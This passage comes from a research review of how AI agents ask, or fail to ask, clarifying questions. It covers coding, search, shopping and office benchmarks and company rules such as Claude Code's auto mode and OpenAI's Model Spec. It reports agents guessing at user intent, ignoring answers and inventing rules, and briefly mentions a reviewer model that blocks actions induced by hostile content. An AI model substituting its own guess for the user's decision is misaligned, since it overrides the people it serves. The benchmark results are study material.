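After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached about 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The absolute rates for the two newest models, Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, are uncertain because one passage in the paper gives 46% and 41.8%, while a table implies about 55% and 62%.

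A second experiment tested whether the models notice missing information. Each model received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Neutral prompt, vague issue | Neutral prompt, full issue | Strong prompt, vague issue | Strong prompt, full issue |
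|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both respects with the strong prompt. Llama asked about full issues as often as about vague ones, and DeepSeek-V2 almost stopped asking when the prompt encouraged questions. The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so it would miss those from an agent that explored for longer first.

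These models are old, but newer agents still differ in how they respond to an instruction to ask questions. Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks and training data, found that a strong instruction raised the average number of questions by 4.2 in Codex but by only 0.9 in Claude Code. Even with the best instructions, all the agents did much worse than when they had the full information from the start.

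### What agents do with the answers

Ambig-SWE also estimates how much information a model gains from the user's answers by measuring how much they change a numerical representation of what the model knows about the task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored almost the same (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of issues and Haiku 26.8%. The paper concludes that using information matters as much as obtaining it. However, each model solved about 80% as many issues as it did when given the full issue, so Sonnet may have solved more simply because it is better at coding.

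There is clearer evidence that Qwen 3 Coder wasted answers. In runs the researchers examined, it searched the code to find which files to change even though the user had already told it. It solved 52% of issues when it had learned the file locations and 55% when it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with file locations and 38% without, but it obtained them for only 9% of issues. The issues with and without file locations may also have differed in difficulty, because the models chose when to ask about files.

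### A separate agent for noticing gaps

A single coding agent has to watch for missing information while it searches, edits and tests. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) splits the work between two roles, with one agent looking for gaps in the request and another writing the code. On a vague version of SWE-Bench Verified, this system solved 69.4% of the 500 issues, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent, a difference of 41 issues. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

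The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, as a good detector should if complex tasks have more gaps that matter. But Matsnev's shopping agents showed that difficulty and vagueness differ, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the questions addressed the right issues.

The method from *Ask or Assume?* did less well on other tasks. In the *CONTRA* experiments on programming tasks, it often failed to ask necessary questions. CONTRA had a higher F1 than this method with all four models, and also beat Claude Code and OpenHands when all three used the same model.

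### New software for a client

Building new software leaves more to ask about than fixing a bug. In *SWE-CLAR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some files, and can ask a simulated client unlimited questions. A supervising model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. The agent must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

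The researchers tested two models under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM. These are some of the largest gains from clarification in any coding benchmark, but they are partly due to the tests. To run the same tests on every agent's software, the researchers had to set how the program starts, what input it takes and what output it returns, and the agent can learn some of this only by asking. A real client might accept several designs, so agents that can't ask would probably do better in practice than these figures suggest.

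Nine models passed between 39% and 67% of the tasks when they were allowed to ask questions. GPT-6 Astra did best, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

### Requirements that emerge during the work

The client in SWE-Clar answers everything before the work starts. Many users instead give a short instruction, look at the result and say what is wrong with it. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates the most common kind of user in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. This user resembles a senior developer, writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details. The simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code after each revision and raises one problem at a time.

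The researchers converted 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and kept the original tests.

| Model | Solved, all requirements at the start | Solved, requirements revealed gradually | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – |
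| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The strongest models thus succeeded about half as often and cost two to four times as much. The simulator discourages questions, because it is instructed to act as a busy person who dislikes long interviews, answers one thing at a time and often replies "your call". The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent copes when it can't get the requirements in advance, and the results aren't evidence that asking fails.

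But the user's reluctance explains only a small part of the loss. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user that supplied the requirements when asked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of tasks with this user, compared with 25.3% and 22.7%, respectively, with the demanding user in a matched run. Both were still about 20 percentage points below their results with complete requirements. Results also depend on which model plays the user. Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of tasks when GPT-5.5 played the demanding user and 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 did.

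Some agents worked out most of the requirements from the code. In one task, the user wanted a library catalog to match imported authors by external identifiers as well as by name, and to report conflicts. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both received only a brief request. GPT-5.5's first plan covered 96% of the full requirements, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19%. GPT-5.5 had read enough of the project to see where conflicts could arise and how to save merged records.

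### Missing, misunderstood and forgotten requirements

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review 287 failed runs to find out why agents failed with the demanding user. A failure could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Share of all causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never received the requirement | About 12% | The tests called a function with one input, but the user had described only a version with two. |
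| The agent misunderstood it or made a bad assumption | About 14% | The agent treated a list of errors as a single error. |
| The agent forgot an earlier requirement | About a third | The agent added a way to replace an active program but not the notice that the replaced program should receive. |
| The agent understood it but made a coding mistake | About a third | A counter for transmitted data stayed at zero. |
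| A later change broke working code | The rest | A fallback that the agent had fixed stopped working after further revisions. |

Most failures therefore happened after the agent had the information. The simulator also accounts for part of the share in the first row, because it never mentioned those requirements. By the end of their runs, GPT-5.5 and both Claude models had addressed more than 90% of the task goals on average, according to a model that reviewed their code. But they passed the tests on only 19% to 27% of tasks. An agent might avoid some of these failures by writing down the requirements and checking its final patch against each one, but the study didn't test this.

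SWE-Clar separates understanding from coding more directly. Once the agent has finished asking questions, the researchers make two copies of its conversation. In one, the agent builds the software. In the other, it answers an average of about five questions per task about what the client wants, and another model grades its answers. Because the copies are separate, these questions can't give the agent hints while it builds the software.

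Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. They explained another 6% to 8% of all requirements correctly but built software that failed the matching tests. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when its explanation was wrong.

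Small error rates add up because the software has to meet every requirement. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of five requirements will meet all five only 59% of the time. Better questions alone can't solve this. Even with complete requirements, Luna failed a quarter of the tasks and GLM failed 29%.

### When the user doesn't know the answer

Sometimes an agent does exactly what the user asked and the user still doesn't get what they need. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out. The user says, "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

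The user doesn't know why payments time out, so the agent has to read the records instead of asking. It could then ask whether to skip orders that customers have already paid for, but by then the answer is obvious.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks around this kind of gap. Each task has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project's code, its records or experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. When a submission fails, the simulated user reports a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent can try again. It can make up to four submissions in total. The table gives the range of success rates across eight leading models.

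| Instructions | First submission | Up to four submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, and the agent follows them literally | 0–19% | 6–39% |
| Partial, and the agent treats them as evidence of what the user needs | 3–28% | 23–63% |
| Complete | 61–83% | – |

Telling the agent to look beyond the wording helped every model, but each still scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the first submission than with complete instructions. Making the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

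Feedback helped less than it could have. Agents fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after, but didn't fix the other 40% in either. For 84% of those unfixed problems, the same model met the requirement when it had complete instructions. The most common mistake was to fix the case the user reported without working out the general rule. For example, an agent might refund one customer without preventing further double charges.

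In an audit of 100 failed runs, 25 agents made up a rule when the project documented a different one. Another 21 never fixed a problem that their own check had displayed. Having the information wasn't enough, as with the answers that Qwen 3 Coder ignored. A further 24 runs, mostly by small open models, broke down entirely, for instance because the agent kept repeating the same command.

### Do real users leave out the same details?

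How much asking helps in these tests depends on what the researchers removed from the issues. In Ambig-SWE, they instructed a model to write summaries too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue. On average, the summaries kept 18% of the original words and 9% of the specific names. A person reporting a bug would often include an error message or a function name. One real issue in the paper names the command, the option and the two functions involved. Another is a request for "ASCII printing for Singularity Functions" with almost no further detail, so very vague issues do occur. But a benchmark in which every issue is this vague probably overstates how much asking would help with a typical one, especially since missing error messages did the most harm in CLARITI's tests.

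To study real users, Liu and colleagues had people review 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of these sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. The reviewers judged that an agent could have inferred about 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Liu and colleagues describe these requirements as inferable from the project, but the reviewers also counted evidence that appeared during the session, such as an error message, so an agent could not have foreseen all of them at the start.

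The other 48% had to come from the user. An early question could have obtained them only if the user already knew the answer, and the reviewers didn't assess whether the user did.

SWE-Clar's gaps are closer to real ones because the researchers derived them from conversations between clients and freelancers. But they selected only jobs with at least 20 messages and eight payment milestones, which excludes simple jobs that needed little discussion. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients added after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that clients know much of what they left out and can supply it early, although the timestamps don't show whether the freelancer had already started work.

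## How much asking helps search, shopping and office agents

Tests can show whether a coding agent's patch works, but a literature review or the choice of a travel mug has no such tests. The user has to judge the result and may miss what is wrong with it. In *PersonaCUABench*, where agents did web tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, simulated users thought the agent had finished 56% of the tasks it had failed. That share fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website.

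Preferences also matter more here than in coding, since two shoppers who send the same request may want different products. Early mistakes spread because each search builds on the last. An agent that picks the wrong company at the first step will then look up that company's products and managers, and find real facts about them.

### Gaps along a search

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, which tests agents on searches that can be unclear at several points. It has 211 questions, mainly in Chinese. Annotators began with chains of facts that each led to one answer, then made one to three links in each chain unclear, for a total of 463 unclear links. These can be a description that fits several things (38%), a false detail (27%), a fact that depends on the date or version (24%) or a ranking without a stated standard (11%).

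One question has four steps:

1. Which country is the "Land of Hajimi"? No country has that nickname. The user means the "Land of Windmills", the Netherlands.
2. Which Chinese footballer had a trial in 2013 with the team from that country's seat of government? The answer is Wang Chu.
3. Whom did he replace as a substitute in a league match in March or April? He came on in two matches, for a different player each time.
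4. Where was that player born?

At step 1, a search finds nothing, which gives the agent a reason to ask. At step 3, both matches lead to a real player with a real birthplace, so a wrong choice looks as good as the right one. Agents generally handled false details better than descriptions that fit several things. If the agent asks about the right point, a simulated user gives it a prepared clue, such as the date of the match.

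The benchmark scores detection, questions and final answers separately. Detection is an F1 score for asking at the unclear steps and not at the clear ones, so an agent that notices an ambiguity but guesses anyway counts as having missed it. The question score is how often the agent asked about what was unclear and then got past the step. The final answer is marked right or wrong.

Ten models attempted the benchmark with a neutral prompt and with one that warned them about ambiguity. The table shows their averages.

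| | Neutral prompt | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection F1 | 45.3% | 64.9% |
| Questions per task | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Questions that hit the gap and led past the step | 82% | 81% |
| Steps passed | 50.1% | 57.6% |
| Correct final answers | 28.6% | 33.7% |

The warning nearly doubled the number of questions without making them worse, but accuracy rose by only five points. The average task has 2.2 unclear steps, and agents asked only about one question per task even with the warning. Some of the new questions also replaced guesses that would have been right.

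Agents also make ordinary search mistakes. When Tao and colleagues gave five of the models clear versions of the questions, their average accuracy was 63%, compared with 30% on the unclear versions without the warning and 36% with it. The warning closed less than a fifth of the gap. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 40.8% to 53.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7 improved its detection by 20 points but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

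### Searching more, guessing or asking

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 unclear steps that nine of the models all reached.

| What the agent did | Share of cases | Passed the step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 31% | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 35% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 32% | 93.4% |

Agents almost never asked before searching. Long searches did slightly worse than quick guesses, but this comparison is observational, and agents probably searched longest on the hardest steps, which could explain the difference. The advantage of asking is much larger than that difference, but it depends on a simulated user whose clues single out the right candidate. Even so, searching more cannot reveal which match the user had in mind.

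Guessing may have worked fairly well because some questions contain other clues. In one question, two games from the same studio fit the phrase "won an award", but the question also calls the game a sequel, which is true of only one of them.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, has 210 questions that each fit both a famous answer and a little-known one, and the little-known one is always correct. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, scored 14% when it could search and ask yes-or-no questions. When models were given the missing details, the best score was 71.5%. Forcing a model to ask before answering raised its accuracy from 14% to 40%, but asking would probably help less in ordinary searches, where the obvious guess is often right.

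### Working out what the user wants

DiscoBench's accuracy scores depend on both understanding the user and finding the answer. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured only whether the agent identified the task. The agent never had to carry it out. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of choosing actions without seeing everything that matters. Here, the hidden part is what the user wants.

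The tasks involve buying a product on Amazon, producing a professional document or doing technical work in a computer's terminal. A simulated user opens with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when the target is a toy excavator. The user's idea becomes more definite as the conversation brings up relevant details. The agent has up to 15 turns and ends the conversation when it decides it has enough information.

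After each turn, the researchers have the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation. Only one is correct, so a random guess would be right 6.7% of the time. The table shows how often 14 models, on average, ranked the correct task first after the last turn.

| Opening request | Shopping | Professional documents | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
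| Moderate | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Concrete | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

Models identified most professional and terminal tasks when the request was concrete, so their low scores on abstract requests come mainly from details that didn't come up in conversation. Shopping scores stayed low even for concrete requests, probably because the wrong candidates are real products from the same Amazon search, and several might suit the user equally well. The 22% measures how often an agent identified one particular listing, so shoppers might be satisfied more often than that.

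Dai and colleagues explain each model's performance by how good its first guess is, how much the conversation improves that guess, and when the model commits to an answer. Suppose a model ranks 15 products, and the right one is eighth after the first turn and third when the model commits. If scores fall evenly from 1 for first place to 0 for last, the first guess scores 0.50, the conversation adds 0.36, and the final score is 0.86.

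First guesses after abstract requests were mostly wrong, so agents depended on the conversation that followed. Each model talked for about the same number of turns whatever the kind of task. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions committed to a guess after one or two turns on average, although agents were prompted to keep asking until they were confident. Gemini and Claude models took about four to six turns, and Qwen3.5 9B took six to nine.

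Longer conversations didn't always lead to better results. On abstract shopping requests, GPT-5.4 identified the right product 13% of the time, Qwen3.5 9B 16%, and Qwen3.5 35B 54%. For some models, the ranking got worse during the conversation. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use.

### Are people better at this?

People scored 48% in a test where 50 of them each played the assistant for one of five products, and the simulated shopper opened with a concrete request. With the same products and requests, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%, and the median model about 25%. People's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance. The paper's abstract compares the models' 22% to 32% with 48% for people "in the same setting", but those model scores are for abstract requests.

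The result also depended on the product. People did much better than the models at identifying an antacid and a pair of rubber boots. But they identified the right dog treats only two thirds of the time, while half of the models got them right every time.

People came last on the paper's combined score, with 0.64 against 0.70 to 1.10 for the models. The score rewards ranking the right product high and subtracts a little for each turn. Long conversations can't fully explain the result, because even if everyone had used all 15 turns, a score of 0.64 would mean that people ranked the right product about sixth on average, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked it fifth or higher. People put the right product first more often, but when they didn't, they tended to rank it low. They may not have taken much care over the rest of the list.

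A second test is better evidence that people asked more useful questions than the models did. Dai and colleagues had the models identify the product from the people's conversations. The median model was right 49.5% of the time, about twice as often as with its own conversations. The models could therefore identify the product from a good conversation but were worse at holding one.

To check their simulator, the researchers also had real people describe something they had bought. Three models identified the product 41% of the time with real people and 42% with simulated users. The real people already knew what they wanted, so the check doesn't cover users who have only a vague idea.

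### Questions about preferences

Shoppers, like other users, often work out what they want as they go. *Beyond expert users* (2026) notes that shoppers find questions about some product features much harder to answer than others. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents work with users, includes preferences that users discover only when the agent shows them relevant information. An agent might learn more by showing a shopper two travel mugs than by asking about insulation.

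Even when preferences are fixed, asking early doesn't always help. In *EComAgentBench*, Du, Li and Zhang (2026) divided each shopper's requirements among the request, a profile and details the agent could learn only by asking. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, chose an acceptable product in 57.1% of 662 tasks. It asked questions in at most a fifth of tasks, usually after the halfway point, while GPT-5.4 asked in every task, usually near the start. Yet Opus met almost as many of the requirements reserved for questions as GPT-5.4 did (69% versus 71%). All the requirements describe the same product, so an agent that finds it from the other details meets the hidden ones too. The benchmark may therefore understate how much asking helps when a hidden preference would change the choice.

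*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent can infer from what it has to ask. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone, where the agent can read the user's activity history. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required actions but completed only 47.7% of tasks with every detail right. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, while the other models asked for 11% to 26%. About a third of what Opus asked for was irrelevant, already in the history or already requested. When the researchers added a separate clarification phase, agents asked more questions and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was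 unnecessary.

### Research reports

Agents that write research reports rarely ask clarifying questions. Wen and colleagues removed three kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks: the scope (such as the period or population), technical terms and the user's preferences. They then recorded whether the agents asked the user, stated an assumption or showed no awareness of a gap. The table gives the range of results across the benchmarks when all three kinds of detail were missing or vague. The last column shows how much less fully the answers met the original question's scoring criteria than answers to the complete question did.

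| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu 8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% | 36–63% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% | 40–60% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% | 26–65% |

The "unaware" group may include agents that noticed the gap without mentioning it, since the classification relies on their written reasoning and answers. Nobody replied to the agents that asked, so the study can't show how much of the lost quality a reply would have recovered.

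Vague terms and missing scope usually did more harm than missing preferences. On one benchmark, DR Tulu scored 0.79 with the complete question, 0.57 with vague terms, 0.62 without the scope and 0.69 without the preferences. Preferences might matter more to real users than they do to these scores, because scoring criteria that focus on content would not penalize a report for being in the wrong format.

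When all three kinds of detail were missing or vague, fewer of the words in the agents' search queries came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agents had retrieved. The agents were probably filling in the missing details with their own assumptions. They also found more new documents, but didn't use more of what they had read when writing later queries.

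One question was about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap prey. When "a fungus" replaced the name, DR Tulu also wrote about structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

### Why noticing, asking and finishing are separate abilities

Su and Cardie's models rarely asked about the ambiguities they recognized. Tao and colleagues think that when search agents searched many times and then guessed, they had often recognized the ambiguity too, since repeated searches suggest that they had found several candidates.

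Models that ask more often don't necessarily ask better questions, either. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about seven questions per 100 DiscoBench tasks, but 89.5% of them addressed the missing information and got the agent past the step. MiniMax M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 61% of its questions succeeded. Qwen's rate is based on fewer than 20 questions, but the two models clearly need different improvements. A prompt that encourages questions might help Qwen, while MiniMax needs to ask better ones.

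Skill at the task also doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand the request. Dai and colleagues tested 14 models, which scored between 81% and 88% at ranking products for complete shopping requests. With vague requests, the models' average ranking scores for the right product ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where first place scores 1.

As in the coding tests, having the information wasn't always enough. In *PersonaCUABench*, nine models met an average of 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions, but 44% when simulated users put the requests in their own words. In 60% of the cases where the score fell, the agent had acted on what the user asked for and still got something wrong. Only 17% of the cases came solely from requirements the user had never mentioned. In another 11%, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, for example so the user could review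 a draft, and the scoring counted this as a failure.

This helps explain why forcing the agent to ask questions didn't work there. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' own requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks such as sending an email, the forced question also lowered its score with the original instructions, from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the instructions.

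Suppose an agent notices 80% of gaps, asks a useful question about 80% of those and uses 80% of the answers correctly. It would resolve 51% of gaps. If a warning made it notice every gap, it would resolve 64%. In a task with two independent gaps, it would resolve both 26% of the time without the warning and 41% with it. These figures leave out lucky guesses, which reduce the benefit of asking.

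## What deployed agents are told to do and how often they ask

In most tests so far, researchers wrote the prompt, and it often encouraged questions. In a product, the company decides what instructions the prompt gives about asking questions, which tools the agent has for asking them, and which settings the user can change. These decisions matter because a model that asks often in one harness may almost stop asking in another, as *AM-Bench* found.

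### Question tools and planning stages

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks questions through the AskUserQuestion tool. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) says Claude could already ask in plain text, but answering seemed to take users longer than it should. Two other designs failed before the developers built the tool. They first let Claude attach questions to a finished plan, but this confused the model, and the user's answers might have contradicted the plan. They then told Claude to write its questions in a format that software could display as a form, but it sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. The AskUserQuestion tool shows the questions in a window and stops the agent until the user answers. Anthropic says the tool works well but gives no measurements.

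According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the tool takes one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. An agent could ask the office worker "Calendar or fiscal quarter?" and "Gross or net?" in a single interruption. Developers who build their own programs on Claude have to add a way for the worker to type another answer when neither option is what the worker meant.

Some agents can't use the tool. Claude can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which don't have it. A subagent that finds two sales ledgers has to pick one or report the problem to the main agent. Developers can also remove the tool by accident if they restrict Claude to a list of tools that doesn't include it. So an agent may not ask about a gap even though the model noticed it.

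Other developers have copied the design. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a version for Java programs that also works with models from OpenAI and Google. In its example, a user asks which EU country to visit next, and the assistant asks about interests, season and budget before recommending any.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. In most sessions, it can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. Clarifying questions are especially common at this stage, before the agent has built anything on a guess. The plan also lets the user catch misunderstandings that the agent didn't ask about. For example, a worker who reads "insert gross sales for the calendar quarter" in the plan can object before the agent does it.

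OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got a similar tool in early 2026. Rao's *Feat*, the code change that added it, allowed one to three questions at a time and recommended asking only one unless several independent decisions were blocking progress. Soon afterwards, Cunningham's *Improve Default mode prompt (less confusion with Plan mode)* documented the tool as available only in Codex's plan mode and stated in the default mode's prompt that the model couldn't use it.

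An early version of Codex's instructions for plan mode, *plan prompt*, required the model to keep asking questions until the specification was "decision complete". The points to settle included the technical approach, data flow, edge cases, tests and rollout. This should leave few gaps, but it doesn't take into account how useful each question is. A user who wants a small script may have no opinion on most of these points.

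### What the companies' rules say

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, it instructed the assistant to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This instruction is close to the value-of-information rule.

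OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A new subsection on context explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Better use of context could make some questions unnecessary, though agents with memory have applied old preferences that no longer held.

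*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. In its summary, a model that receives an ambiguous request should cover all the interpretations if it can, check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. An agent can cover every interpretation in a written answer or with two labeled figures in a report, but not when it has to choose which of two databases to delete.

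The passages Mowshowitz quotes warn against two opposite errors. A model that follows only the literal instructions fails in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces the user's judgment with its own. For example, a model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects the office worker to prefer net sales shouldn't treat that expectation as the worker's decision.

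Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level, the highest, to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Controlling side effects limits the damage when an agent guesses wrong, so guessing is riskier when a user overrides the rule. Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus, whose answer was that the change made no practical difference given what users could already do.

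Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behavior, although Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to train their models to do the same.

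### Instructions to keep working

Other instructions from the same companies discourage questions. In a guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model since overtaken by newer ones, OpenAI recommended a prompt that told the model to make reasonable assumptions and "not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". The prompt did allow questions when the model was repeating steps without making progress, such as rereading the same files.

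"Truly blocked" is a poor test of whether a question is worth asking, because an agent can usually keep working when a request omits a prohibition or leaves the target unclear. The prompt therefore permits questions about the gaps that agents already notice most easily and discourages questions about some of the most harmful gaps.

Claude Code's auto mode has a similar instruction. In this mode, a second model reviews Claude's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". Claude still asks questions if the user's prompt explicitly relies on them.

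The reviewing model can't make up for the missing questions. It blocks actions that go beyond the request or seem to result from hostile content Claude has read. But if two actions both fit the request, such as inserting gross sales or inserting net sales, it would permit either one because it can't determine which the user meant.

Auto mode used to be optional. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in it from August 14, 2026. It has since become the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. So Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks but discourages it from asking in the mode where most users now start.

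The two policies make sense together if agents ask questions while planning and then work without interruption. Claude Code's menus suggest this division, since a user who approves a plan can choose to continue in auto mode. But many gaps become apparent only during the work, as in *HiL-Bench*. An agent that discovers mid-task that the ledger has two columns for net sales is then in the mode that discourages asking about it. Users who want to hear about such gaps can say so in the request.

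### When nobody is there to answer

In the earlier example, a question took one minute and a mistake wasted 20, so the agent had to be more than 95% sure to act without asking. If the user has gone home, a question may hold up the work until morning. Suppose that delay is as bad for the user as losing 30 minutes. Asking is then worse than making the 20-minute mistake, so the agent should act on its best guess, however unsure it is. But if the mistake would destroy data that takes ten hours (600 minutes) to rebuild, the threshold is 1 − 30/600, which is 95% again.

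The right default for an unattended run therefore depends on whether the action can be undone. For work that is easy to undo, the agent should make a choice, record it where the user will see it and continue. If a step can't be undone, the agent should do all the other work it can and leave that step for the user, along with the question.

Products only partly support this. AskUserQuestion stops the agent until the answer arrives, whereas the agent that Wang and colleagues modeled kept working on other parts of the task while it waited. Each question therefore delays the task more than it needs to. Claude's harness can save the session, exit and resume later, so a developer doesn't have to keep a program running all night to wait for an answer.

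Claude Code can also run non-interactively, for example as a step in an automated script. If the developer hasn't chosen a mode, recent versions start these runs in manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval, unless the developer has allowed it in advance or supplied a program that decides whether to approve it. This is stricter than the default when a user is present. It limits the harm a wrong guess can do but doesn't make a wrong guess less likely. An agent with permission to edit the report can still insert the wrong figure.

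The user is probably present most of the time. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025. A user may well have left the desk during a turn that long.

The study also analyzed separate data on other companies' agents that run on Claude. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected a person where there was none. People may therefore be least available on complex tasks, where Claude Code asks the most questions.

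Only 0.8% of these agents' actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that an unattended agent can usually act before asking. But a task can contain hundreds of actions, and at that rate, a task with 100 would include 0.8 irreversible ones on average.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, using Claude to sort the tasks by complexity and identify why work had stopped. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude Code's questions.

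The researchers drew the reasons from a sample of 500,000 completed turns and another of 500,000 interruptions. The table lists only the most common reasons, so its columns don't add up to 100%.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
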